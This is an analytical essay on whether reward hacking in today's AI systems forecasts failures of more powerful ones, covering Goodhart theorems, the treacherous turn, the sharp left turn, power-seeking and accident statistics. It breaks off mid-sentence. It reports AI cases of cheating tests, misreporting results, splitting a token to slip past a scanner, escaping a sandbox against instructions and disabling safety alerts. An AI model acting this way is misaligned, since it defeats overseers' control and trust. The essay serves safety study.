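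Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. A proxy may be too simple, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. Data from further along the curve would fix that. Or the world may work differently past some boundary. For instance, wind speed is related to height in one way near the ground and in another above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, so someone could learn the lower relationship perfectly and still be wrong higher up. The second case is more troubling for the continuity claim, because no amount of care in ordinary conditions would reveal the error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) similarly argues that extremal failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because behaviour changes sharply as the system scales up.

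### Heavy tails

Developers commonly keep a model's behaviour close to that of the original model by subtracting a penalty from its reward when the two diverge. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines when such a penalty is enough. It defines the proxy reward as *U = V + X*, where *V* is true utility and *X* is the error. The answer depends on how often *X* takes extreme values. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of a value above *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows, so a single extreme case can dominate the total.

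If the error makes the proxy heavy-tailed, a model can achieve an enormous average score while barely diverging from its starting point. If the model raises its chance of exceeding some very high score *t* to *c/t*, its average score rises by about *c*. The divergence this requires shrinks towards zero as *t* grows, because such scores were not very rare to begin with. The penalty for diverging therefore stays small. If true utility is light-tailed, it ends up no higher than at the start.

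The result is the opposite when error and utility are light-tailed and independent, utility has no upper limit, and the proxy's distribution is continuous. As the penalty loosens, the best model under it then reaches arbitrarily high true utility.

"Catastrophic Goodhart" means that the optimisation achieved nothing, which is milder than the name suggests. The theorem shows only that such models exist, not that training would find them. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion for errors that follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's. Among the very top scores, proxy and goal are then negatively correlated, so pushing the score higher selects for worse outcomes.

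Kwa and colleagues found that scores from two open reward models were mostly consistent with light tails. When they searched deliberately for text with extreme scores, they found only modest ones. That is reassuring about those two models, but the theorem also requires error and utility to be independent, which Kwa and colleagues think is false in practice. They also expect that future sources of reward may have heavy tails. A developer who sees only ordinary outputs will find it hard to tell whether the tails are light or heavy, because outputs in the tail seldom appear.

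### Sudden drops

In the curves so far, true reward changes gradually, but Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found that it can also collapse at a threshold. They built nine faulty proxies across four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing and the video game Riverraid. They trained neural networks of increasing size on each proxy. In five of the nine cases, larger networks got a lower true reward, and in four of them the drop was sudden.

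The traffic case is the clearest. The goal was to keep commutes short, and the proxy was the average speed of all cars. The networks controlled a few cars on a slip road. Small networks merged these cars into the main flow, which slowed the other drivers slightly. Larger networks stopped them on the slip road. Average speed rose because the many cars on the main road went faster, but the passengers in the stopped cars never reached their destinations. A proxy can diverge from the goal in this way even if the two agree most of the time. In most of the cases Pan and colleagues examined, proxy and goal were positively correlated.

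Pan and colleagues concluded that extrapolating trends from weaker systems is not enough to keep stronger ones safe, but their evidence has limits. They wrote both the proxies and the true rewards, and some of their choices are debatable. In the COVID simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions early and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. It lost true reward because the public would resent rules imposed before any visible outbreak, though some health officials would prefer that policy. Four of the nine proxies caused no trouble at any network size, which suggests that many errors in a reward are harmless.

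Sudden collapses are a reason to look for proxies that are safe however strong the agent is. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) formalised this idea as "unhackability". The condition is very strict. As Aouad and colleagues summarise it, the proxy must rank every possible strategy in the same order as the true reward, except in trivial cases.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, found a similar pattern in language models. They trained models to write programs and rewarded them for passing an incomplete set of tests that left three ways to cheat, such as returning an object that compares as equal to anything. In their main run, the share of these tests passed rose to 86%, while the share of complete tests passed peaked at 49% around step 100 and then fell to 12%. Larger models also cheated more often. A model with 1.5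 billion parameters ended up cheating 8% of the time, one with 7 billion 48%, and one with 14 billion 65%.

Unlike Pan and colleagues, Beigi and colleagues also found early warnings. During training they showed the model programs that cheat, and asked whether each program was correct, whether a limited test would accept it, and why. The model's ability to explain the cheats passed their chosen threshold about 40 steps before sustained cheating began, and it predicted later cheating even in versions of the model that hardly cheated yet. It also tracked misbehaviour on questions unrelated to programming. So a change in behaviour that looks abrupt may build up gradually inside the model. But Beigi and colleagues knew all three cheats in advance and had the complete tests to compare against, and developers of a real system may have neither advantage.

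By contrast, *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found that stronger models had smaller gaps between their results on visible and hidden tests. It gave coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. All the models did nearly perfectly on the visible tests. The gap was much larger on larger tasks, with its upper end growing by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code, and extra rounds of search did not reliably close it.

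This is a real problem for the view that greater capability always makes reward hacking worse. But the measure captures honest failure as well as cheating. One agent cheated by writing a 2,900-line "compiler" that memorised the test inputs, but a weak programmer who tries and fails to fit the parts together also produces a gap. Some of the improvement in stronger models may therefore come from better programming. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of safety evaluations, declines to infer any general effect of scale from comparisons between models, because they also differ in training, prompting and the tasks set. It cites a comparison within one model family, in which the exploit rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for a version with further reinforcement learning. That fits the view that optimisation pressure matters more than size, though it is only one pair of models.

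### What each kind of change means for the continuity claim

Smooth change helps people who want to start with present systems. In the worked example, each unit of *d* up to the peak adds less true reward than the one before: 0.9, then 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. A developer who measures true reward can see the peak coming and stop. The proxy score keeps rising, so a developer who measures only that gets no warning. In uses like traffic control or epidemic policy, developers may observe the true reward only occasionally or never.

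A sudden change in behaviour is compatible with the claim that the causes are the same. The small network that merged its cars and the large one that parked them had the same faulty reward function. Someone who thought hard about rewarding average speed might have spotted the fault before training anything. But small networks showed no milder version of the harmful behaviour. A safety test that covered only small networks would have found cars merging normally, so opponents of the continuity claim are right that watching weak systems can miss a failure completely.

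*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies the extreme case, in which an agent knows its environment thoroughly and maximises a fixed proxy that scores only outcomes. The paper calls the result catastrophic if it is much worse than what an agent could get by acting with no knowledge at all. An untrained robot that falls over and lies there is useless but does little damage, whereas a superintelligent one that maximised a goal unrelated to what people want might rearrange the world.

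Their main theorem gives the minimum information about people's true preferences that the proxy must contain to avoid this. This minimum is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the agent would need on its list to find one it can bring about. They suggest that a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes to describe and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes, which is more information than any developer could supply.

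The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. Human preferences do not fit this assumption, since someone who knows that a blackout in one city is bad also knows that a blackout in the next city is bad. Marklund and colleagues relax the assumption by grouping similar outcomes together and argue that the requirement could still be enormous, but they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work. The result shows how competence could turn a harmless error into a catastrophe, but does not establish how likely that is for systems anyone will build.

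They also prove what they call Goldilocks' law. For any amount of information, however small, some proxy containing that much beats the uninformed baseline if developers limit the agent's optimisation enough. This holds provided that some uninformed strategies can turn out better than others. Moderate optimisation of an imperfect goal can therefore be useful even where extreme optimisation would be disastrous.

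The mathematics thus supports the continuity claim about causes more than it supports forecasts from small cases. With the same error in the goal, weak optimisation can improve the outcome while strong optimisation makes it worse. Developers can often learn the direction of the error early. For example, a reward model that overvalues length will give long answers higher scores from the start. How much harm the error will do depends on the size of *β*, the thickness of the tail and the position of any threshold, and developers may learn little about the last two from weak optimisation.

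## Why powerful systems may fail in ways weak ones do not

Every failure described so far requires only a system that searches for ways to raise a score that measures the wrong thing. People who want separate research on AGI risk point to failures that occur only if a system can understand the people who oversee it, resist their corrections, use its skills far outside its training, or gain power. A system without these abilities cannot show such failures even in a mild form, so researchers will not find them by studying it. Four such arguments have shaped the debate. People often treat them as one argument, but each depends on a different claim.

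### Good behaviour from a system that is waiting

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn," in which an AI system behaves well while it is weak, then turns on its overseers once it is strong enough to win. He assumes that training has given the system an aim its designers did not intend, that the system understands they would retrain it or switch it off if they noticed this aim, and that it can judge when it would succeed by acting openly. Until that point, behaving well is the best way to pursue the aim.

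If all this is true, the overseers learn very little from good behaviour. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that a model has a harmful aim, and they give it ten independent safety tests. A harmless model passes each test 99% of the time. A harmful model that cannot plan ahead passes half the time, so if the model passes all ten, the chance that it is harmful falls to about 0.01%. But a harmful model that hides its aim also passes 99% of the time, so the chance stays at 10% however many tests the model passes.

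Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, gives an everyday version of the argument in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). Lending someone ten dollars does not show whether you can trust them with a billion. The person does not have to become cleverer to steal the billion, because they can already tell which sum is worth stealing. Likewise, an AI system needs only a better opportunity to turn against its operators, not a leap in ability.

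The argument depends most on the system having good judgement from the start. If systems begin to deceive people before they can do it well, overseers will catch some of them. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, made this point in a comment quoted in a reply to Yudkowsky's post. Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, told interviewers that evidence from more powerful systems was the main thing likely to change his relatively optimistic view. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the *Alignment Newsletter*, one example of such evidence would be a treacherous turn that was not catastrophic.

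This reply works only if systems go through a period of deceiving badly enough to be caught, and if developers then remove the aim behind the deception. Shah and colleagues warn that the second step could go wrong, because if developers use a monitor's alarms as a training signal, the model may learn to hide the bad behaviour instead of giving it up. Each model they catch could then make the next one harder to catch. Researchers have measured signs that current models recognise some tests, which makes hiding easier, though a model can recognise a test without having anything to hide.

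The treacherous turn is mostly compatible with the claim that present accidents and AGI failures have the same causes. The unintended aim could come from the same kind of wrong objective that sent OpenAI's boat in circles around the lagoon. But the boat's designers could see from a few minutes of play that something was wrong.

### Failures that leave no second attempt

A developer whose boat goes in circles can change the reward and train it again. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) argued that there will be a "first critical try" at aligning AGI, after which nobody can start again. He allowed that people might solve the problem if they had a hundred years and could keep retrying. He and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, made the case for general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect everyone to die if anyone uses anything like present methods to build superintelligence,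 meaning AI far more capable than people.

The argument assumes that AI systems will eventually be able to kill everyone if they turn against people. From then on, the methods for preventing this have to work. But people can develop and test those methods only on less dangerous systems, where they would survive a failure. The first real test therefore comes when failure is fatal. This makes disaster likely only if the two situations differ enough to make the methods fail.

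Yudkowsky thinks powerful systems may fail in ways weak ones do not, and he supports this with cases from engineering. NASA's Mars Observer cost $813 million and drew on earlier missions, ground tests and an excellent understanding of the physics, but NASA lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. No test on Earth had reproduced its eleven-month flight. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during that time, collected in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted.

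His other NASA case is the Viking 1 lander, which engineers had designed to receive new software by radio as a safeguard. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the lander's antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction.

He thinks gradual progress does not remove the difficulty. The Mars Observer travelled continuously to Mars and was still lost. He accepts that people can learn from weaker systems. NASA learned a great deal from earlier probes, but not enough to prevent the loss of the Mars Observer.

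Philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024) points out that having only one chance is not alarming in itself. Someone running a small experiment near a supervolcano could never learn from setting it off, but this hardly matters if the experiment is extremely unlikely to cause an eruption. People also sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the Moon landing, by practising on similar problems where less is at stake. The worry is that this kind of practice will not work for AI.

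He ties the critical try to the moment when AI systems could take over if they chose to, and separates four ways this could come about:

| Who would have to seek power | Prospects of preventing the situation |
|---|---|
| One system alone | Best worth aiming for: keep the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single system |
| Several systems working together | Harder, because people may need some AI systems to restrain others; blocking communication between them could help |
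| Several systems acting separately within a short time | Harder still, because blocking communication is not enough |
| Several systems acting separately over a long time | Easier than the short-term case, because people can notice and correct each failure |

The third case could happen without a conspiracy, because a war or natural disaster might weaken human control and give many systems a reason to seek power at once. These distinctions show that the number and timing of critical tries depend partly on where people choose to use AI and how much power they give it.

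Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes giving top priority to safeguards that let people catch and fix a misaligned model. This plan is sensible for early AGI systems, which may be misaligned but unable to take over. But a mistake can disable the means of correction, as happened with the Viking lander.

In the replies to Yudkowsky's post, the two sides disagree about how much knowledge carries over from earlier experiments to the critical try. Christiano had accused Yudkowsky of conflating "you get one critical try" with "you can't learn anything from experiments before it". A defender of Yudkowsky argued that experiments may teach something without teaching enough. If a painter asks whether they will sell enough paintings to pay this month's rent, it does not help to explain that selling paintings brings in money. Another reader agreed that the question is how much knowledge carries over,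 but objected that nothing in the post could settle how much.

That objection seems right. The argument is logically sound, and it shows that surviving many small failures does not guarantee surviving a large one. But neither the loss of the Mars Observer nor the success of the Moon landing can show how likely failure is with AI. That depends on how well safety methods transfer from weaker systems to stronger ones, which people can at least begin to measure before the critical try.

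### When skills carry over and aims do not

One reason to expect poor transfer from weak systems to powerful ones is the "sharp left turn", which Soares described in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects some team to eventually build a system whose abilities generalise far beyond its training, well enough to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. He predicts that the restraints its designers trained into it will not generalise along with its abilities.

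His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and so gave them hunger, sexual desire and other drives that usually had that effect. People's abilities later extended to new problems, such as building rockets, but even when they became clever enough to reason about reproduction, they did not adopt it as their goal. They invented condoms and went on enjoying food for its own sake.

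Soares also gives a reason for the asymmetry. Many tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, because the same logic and physical world lie behind them all. A system with false beliefs will keep failing, so there is steady pressure to correct them. There is no similar pressure towards the goals its designers intended, since accurate beliefs are equally useful for almost any goal. Restraints such as allowing people to shut the system down also get in the way of whatever it is pursuing, and a more capable system will find more reasons to work around them.

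To show how this could surprise a developer, Soares imagines a company called OpenMind. It trains a system to follow spoken objectives in games, to leave a game when an operator removes it, and to give good answers to moral questions. Everything works, and the company concludes that alignment was easy. Then the system's abilities extend well beyond the games. It still reasons accurately about bad outcomes, as it was trained to do, but it starts to avoid shutdown and may deceive its operators about it. The system doesn't need to redesign itself for this to happen. In a follow-up post, Soares reviewed the field's research proposals and explained why he thought the problem was neglected.

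This is partly distributional shift, but ordinary distributional shift usually makes a system less skilled, as unfamiliar accents did with Amodei's speech recogniser. A system that keeps its skill in a new situation but pursues the wrong aim can do much more harm. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and small examples already exist. One agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to pursue keys as a goal too. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests, though it was still good at finding its way around and picking things up.

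Critics mainly object to the claim that capabilities generalise further than alignment. Developers can, to some extent, inspect a system, notice an unwanted drive and change their method, which natural selection could not do. Soares grants that people who foresee the problem have a better chance than natural selection had. The review *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* sets out the opposite case, in which alignment generalises further than capabilities. It traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise the systems. On that account, the evolution analogy is a better fit for an autonomous system that teaches itself than for one that people check at each step.

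Evidence that would settle the matter is unusually hard to get. Soares says that a model's success on moral questions would not reassure him, because it shows only that the model understands what people want. He could change his mind if people understood intelligence much better, or if systems passed certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn. But he cannot say exactly what those thresholds are, and he admits that sceptics may remain unconvinced until it is too late. His opponents face the same problem. In an exchange under the review, a commenter argued that steady scaling allows developers to learn from each generation of models. The reviewer rephrased this, admittedly uncharitably, as a claim that there will never be a sharp left turn because there has not been one yet.

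Concern about generalisation now comes from inside AI companies as well as from outside critics such as Soares. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that generalisation is the fundamental challenge of alignment. He says there is no satisfactory theory of it and that researchers probably won't develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. He thinks progress on alignment may not stay far enough ahead of progress in general intelligence, but he does not say that aims must generalise worse than skills.

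### The usefulness of power

An agent can achieve most goals more easily with money, computing power and freedom from interference, and can achieve hardly any after being switched off. Bostrom argued in 2012 that intelligent agents with very different final goals would therefore tend to pursue the same means, a tendency called instrumental convergence. It would not be visible in a system that has no way to gain power. A chess program, for example, would play better on a larger computer but has no way to order one.

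Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, built a six-step argument partly on this idea. In outline, he argued that by 2070:

1. people will be able to build powerful AI agents at a reasonable cost
2. they will have strong incentives to do so
3. aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use
4. some misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways
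5. this will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power
6. that loss will be an existential catastrophe

The main critique is *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) by the philosopher David Thorstad, which separates three claims that go by the name "instrumental convergence". The weakest is that power would help many agents achieve their goals. A stronger claim is that many agents will pursue power. The argument for catastrophe needs a third claim, that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The first claim does not establish the third, because agents can have other values that limit what they will do. Thorstad could use more money, for example, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

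The misalignment would also have to be large. A system that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, but nobody would have reason to fear it. A system would want to disempower humanity only if it cared far too little about humans losing power, or valued something else so much that it outweighed that loss.

Some researchers have tried to prove that power-seeking is the normal case. Thorstad concentrates on a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They measure the power of a situation *s* by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the rewards it might have:

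*Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]*

*V\** is the value of the best available plan, and *γ* is how much weight the agent gives to future rewards. *R(s)* is the reward for the present situation, which is subtracted because power concerns what the agent can do next. Situations with more options provably have at least as much power under most reward functions, meaning under most ways of shuffling the same rewards among the possible outcomes.

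As a simplified case, suppose a patient agent can settle permanently in any one of 101 end states, one of which is being shut down. If the states all have different rewards and those rewards are assigned at random, shutdown has a 1 in 101 chance of being the best outcome. An agent with randomly chosen goals would therefore almost always avoid it.

Thorstad raises three objections. First, the theorem concerns avoiding shutdown, which matters mainly once a system already wants something terrible, and it does not explain why a system would want that. Second, the threat looks easy to remove. Designers could replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland contained 900 end states and there were 100 outside it, the same shuffling would send the agent to Dreamland nine times out of ten. Third, if that result seems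 absurd, then counting states is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

His deepest objection is that we learn little about the values an agent was likely to get by shuffling its values. A decent person who helps an old lady cross the road does not do so by luck, even though there are many more ways to harm her. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made a similar point in Lempel, Wiblin and Harris's interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (2020). Most possible arrangements of an aeroplane's windows leave at least one open, but nobody expects to fly in such a plane, because builders choose the one arrangement that works. The likelihood of harmful goals therefore depends on whether the training process favours harmless ones to a similar degree.

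These objections succeed against the theorem as an argument for catastrophe, but Thorstad's evidence that training favours harmless goals is weaker. He asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds. That answer may not predict how the model would act, since the models that METR caught cheating also disavowed cheating when asked.

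Thorstad may also ask for more than Carlsmith's argument requires. He wants proof that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue catastrophic power, while Carlsmith's fourth step refers only to "some" misaligned systems. If a single system could take over, a good record for most systems would not refute the argument, but someone would still have to show that such a system is likely.

Current agents do pursue access as a means to other goals. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was given a problem, found that other systems had submitted successful private solutions, and tried to recover them from the system that checked the answers. A scanner blocked its first attempt after detecting a login token, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces and later rejoined them. It wrote openly that it was doing this to get around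 the scanner. This is a small case of Thorstad's second claim, since the model sought access only to finish its task, but it is far from being a case of the third.

### What people infer from gradual progress

Opponents of these arguments often reply that AI improves step by step, so people will have time to find and fix problems. The most careful version of this view is Shah and colleagues' assumption of approximate continuity, which allows sudden improvements only if they are not too large, too frequent or too general. A jump is too large if a model goes from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably in a single step.

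From this they infer that they can test their methods as they go, and that those methods have to work only for the next several increases in scale. For example, they can strengthen the sandboxes that confine AI systems before any system can copy itself out. If one step instead led from a chatbot to a system that could do all economically useful work, they think some major problem would very likely catch them unprepared.

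Their evidence comes mostly from benchmarks. In one study, researchers could predict broad test scores to within 20 percentage points after a tenfold increase in computing power. In another, researchers predicted average error on 17 tasks to within one point using a twentieth of the computing power. Results on single tasks were less predictable, but the team found only a few tasks in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% correct in one step. One of these cases involved GPT-4, which probably had about ten times the computing power of its predecessor.

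Frequent, broad jumps in capability without matching jumps in the inputs would falsify the assumption of approximate continuity. Fast progress alone would not falsify it, but could leave people very little time to react, so Shah and colleagues expect to need AI systems to help with the safety work. Pachocki expects capability jumps over the next few years at least as large as those since 2023. Such jumps would be compatible with approximate continuity, but that would offer little reassurance.

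In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had once thought of AGI as a sudden moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. This was partly why it had held back GPT-2, an early language model. By 2025 it saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. It concluded that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, so releasing systems helps safety. An earlier OpenAI statement, quoted in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, described gradual release as a way to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios.

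OpenAI gave no test of its assumption comparable to the one from Shah and colleagues, but its conclusion would be wrong if serious failures regularly appeared in one generation of models without useful warning from the previous one. The company partly allowed for this by calling lessons from earlier models useful but not definitive. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* made the different criticism that people who wait for visible effects from an exponentially improving technology will respond too late. In September 2026, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

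Garfinkel's doubts about the classic arguments depend heavily on progress being gradual. He thinks those arguments often assume that one system will make a huge jump in capability, and that they apply vague ideas such as "optimisation power" and "goals" to thought experiments. They also treat human preferences as too subtle to specify, although machine learning already produces behaviour that nobody can specify, such as recognising faces. If advanced AI spreads gradually through the economy, he expects people to see mild versions of any fundamental safety problem first. He does not think this guarantees a good response, since people saw climate change coming and have still not done enough about it. He does not oppose safety research, but he complained that the published arguments were too weak given how much money and how many careers depended on them.

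Shah's early estimates show how much the risk can depend on this assumption. In the *Alignment Newsletter*, he estimated about a 90% chance that AI would avoid an existential catastrophe without extra work by people focused on the long-term future. He had given a 70% chance of doom if AI advanced in a sudden leap, though he was much less sure of that figure. Both estimates were rough personal judgements made long before current systems existed.

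### Smooth progress with a new kind of failure

The kind of failure could change suddenly even if capability grows gradually. Suppose a model with a harmful aim values a successful seizure of power at 100, ordinary obedience at 10 and getting caught at 0. If its chance of success is *p*, it will try when *100p* is greater than 10, that is, when *p* is above 10%. Now suppose each new model is slightly more capable than the last, so that *p* starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point each time. The first ten models never try, but the eleventh does, even though it is only slightly more capable than the tenth.

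The same example shows when gradual progress would help. The eleventh model has only an 11% chance of success, so its overseers will probably catch it and learn what its goal was. But if obedience is worth 90 to the model, it will not act until its chance of success is above 90%, so the first attempt anyone sees will probably succeed. Whether people get a warning depends on how much the system stands to lose, which can't be determined by measuring its capabilities.

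During an internal test, OpenAI's long-running model found a better way to train a small language model. It was instructed to post the result only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but the public benchmark's instructions called for posting results on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and the model followed those. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox that was supposed to block outside access, found one and posted the result publicly. Earlier models had usually stopped when they reached such a barrier. The new model's ability differed only in degree, in that it kept trying for longer, but this led to a breach that OpenAI's existing safety tests had not been designed to catch.

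Both sides can fairly cite this case. The old tests missed the failure, as people who expect new dangers would predict. But it happened during limited use under monitoring, and OpenAI was able to pause access, write new tests and strengthen its safeguards. A milder version had also appeared in earlier models, which, according to OpenAI, gave up on posting to GitHub because they were less persistent and could not find a way out of the sandbox. Their failures looked harmless because the sandbox held, but the instruction to stay off GitHub had not stopped them.

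## What a record of past accidents can say about catastrophes

The models that stopped at the edge of OpenAI's sandbox left a record of small failures before one of their successors escaped. If small failures reliably come before large ones, developers could count them to estimate how near a large one is. Industrial safety engineers have tried this for almost a century, with mixed results.

### The accident triangle

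In 1931 Herbert William Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published a ratio based on more than 75,000 accident reports. For every accident that caused a major injury, he counted 29 that caused minor injuries and 300 that caused none. Heinrich concluded that preventing minor accidents would also reduce major ones.

His conclusion depends on an assumption similar to the continuity claim about causes. *A chemical accident cause text mining method based on improved accident triangle* explains that the triangle implies similar risk factors contribute to serious and minor accidents. On that basis, British railways and Australian mines study their near misses for signs of weakness.

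Later counts gave very different ratios. Frank Bird's 1966 analysis of 1.7 million reports found 10 minor injuries for each serious one. A 1991 study of confined spaces found 1.2 minor injuries for each serious injury or death, presumably because a worker who runs out of air in a tank rarely escapes with a minor injury. Nobody can check Heinrich's figures, because his files are lost.

Even a stable ratio would not show that preventing minor accidents prevents major ones. Better gloves in a factory will reduce cut hands but not explosions. Martin Anderson and Michael Denkl argued in 2010 that the oil and gas industry had concentrated on the wrong accidents. Its minor accidents had fallen considerably, but deaths had not fallen for five to eight years. However, *Detection of Common Causes between Air Traffic Serious and Major Incidents* cites statistical work that supports Heinrich for occupational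 accidents. The triangle may well hold for something like falls from ladders, where the same slip can cause a bruise or a broken neck.

People now make Heinrich's inference about AI. A report quoted in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) treats cheating on small tasks as a sign of trouble where the stakes are higher. It also found that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less than earlier ones. If small failures predict large ones, this decline should be reassuring about catastrophes too. That depends on whether small and large failures have a common cause, and the case of a refinery in Texas shows how badly the inference can fail.

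### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a distillation tower while restarting it. Flammable liquid overflowed into a drum that vented to the open air, and the resulting vapour cloud exploded. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

In 2007 a panel on safety at BP's American refineries, led by former US secretary of state James Baker, reported that the company had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that its major hazards were under control. Injury rates mostly reflect slips, falls and similar accidents to individual workers, and contain almost no information about whether a tower is likely to overflow.

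Better evidence was available. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the same vent had released flammable material in eight serious incidents in earlier years, and that the liquid in the tower had risen too high during most start-ups. BP had investigated only three of the eight. So small accidents of the same kind did give warning of the explosion, but BP was watching a different kind.

An AI developer could repeat BP's mistake by watching only how often a model openly cheats. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that offer an opportunity to cheat. It cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, and on most tasks it hardly cheated at all. When the automatic grader flagged some runs, peralice first suspected a bug in the grader, but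 the model had misreported numbers in its own code, and the difference materially changed what its solutions did. According to peralice, Fable 5.2 seemed to lie, overclaim and exploit weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 did. The work took only a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it shows how one failure rate can fall while a related one stays about the same.

### Accidents that no single fault explains

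The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a different reason to doubt that past accidents can predict the next one. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people design them. The parts of these systems interact in ways nobody foresees, and the systems are tightly coupled, meaning that one event quickly leads to the next and leaves little time to step in.

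At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean it had closed. They then cut back the emergency cooling because another instrument indicated too much water. None of these faults alone would have melted the core.

Testing parts separately does not help much with such accidents. A plant with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three, and the parts in most of these combinations will never have been under stress together. Safety devices add more parts. Perrow agreed that large accidents usually have very small beginnings, but these are so common and varied that counting them does not show which will grow.

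OpenAI has had a minor accident of this type. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack. The agent interpreted this as covering the notifications from its own safety monitoring, and disabled them. The instruction and the decision to send alerts through Slack were each ordinary, but together they left the monitoring system unable to send alerts.

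*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) applies a similar idea to AI as a whole. It classes accidents as a "risk amplifier", because complex systems interact in unexpected ways even when everyone means well, and warns of failures that cascade through connected infrastructure. Perrow's critics would answer that organisations can manage tightly coupled systems. Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers, and found crews that ran dangerous operations for years with very few accidents. But those crews had long experience of equipment that changed slowly, whereas AI developers replace their models every few months.

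### How much a clean record rules out

Suppose a developer tests a model *n* times, where *n* is large, and sees no failures. If the model fails in a share *p* of runs and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is *(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate compatible with the record at 95% confidence. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this rate is about *3/n*. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

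After 30,000 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a model that does a million runs a day would fail 100 times a day. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the tests cannot show it. To bring this upper limit down to one failure a day, the developer would need three million clean runs. For a failure so harmful that even one in ten years would be too many, the developer would need about 11 billion clean runs.

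The rule also assumes that the runs are independent. The 30,000 runs may consist of 300 scenarios repeated 100 times each. If each scenario makes the model fail either every time or never, the repeats add no information. The limit is then 3 in 300, or 1%, which would allow 10,000 failures a day.

In September 2026 OpenAI added a similar warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, the safety document published with the model. OpenAI wrote that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

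Engineers in other industries, such as aviation, also can't run enough trials to measure the rate of very rare failures directly, so they rely on physics, component tests and measurements of how close each part came to breaking. A test that records only pass or fail leaves out this last kind of information.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that a model fails on a given query, rather than recording only whether it fails. This gives some information about failures that have not yet appeared in testing. A model that refuses a dangerous request every time in testing may still have a one in a million chance of answering it. Across many queries, most of the risk comes from the few that are much more likely than the rest to produce a failure.

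The method gives each query a score, *−log(−log p)*, where *p* is its probability of producing the bad behaviour. Jones and colleagues take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates them to the logarithm of the share of queries scoring at least as high. They then extend the line to much larger numbers of queries. In practice, this means that each tenfold increase in queries shrinks *−log p* for the worst query by the same factor. If that factor were one half, a developer might see this:

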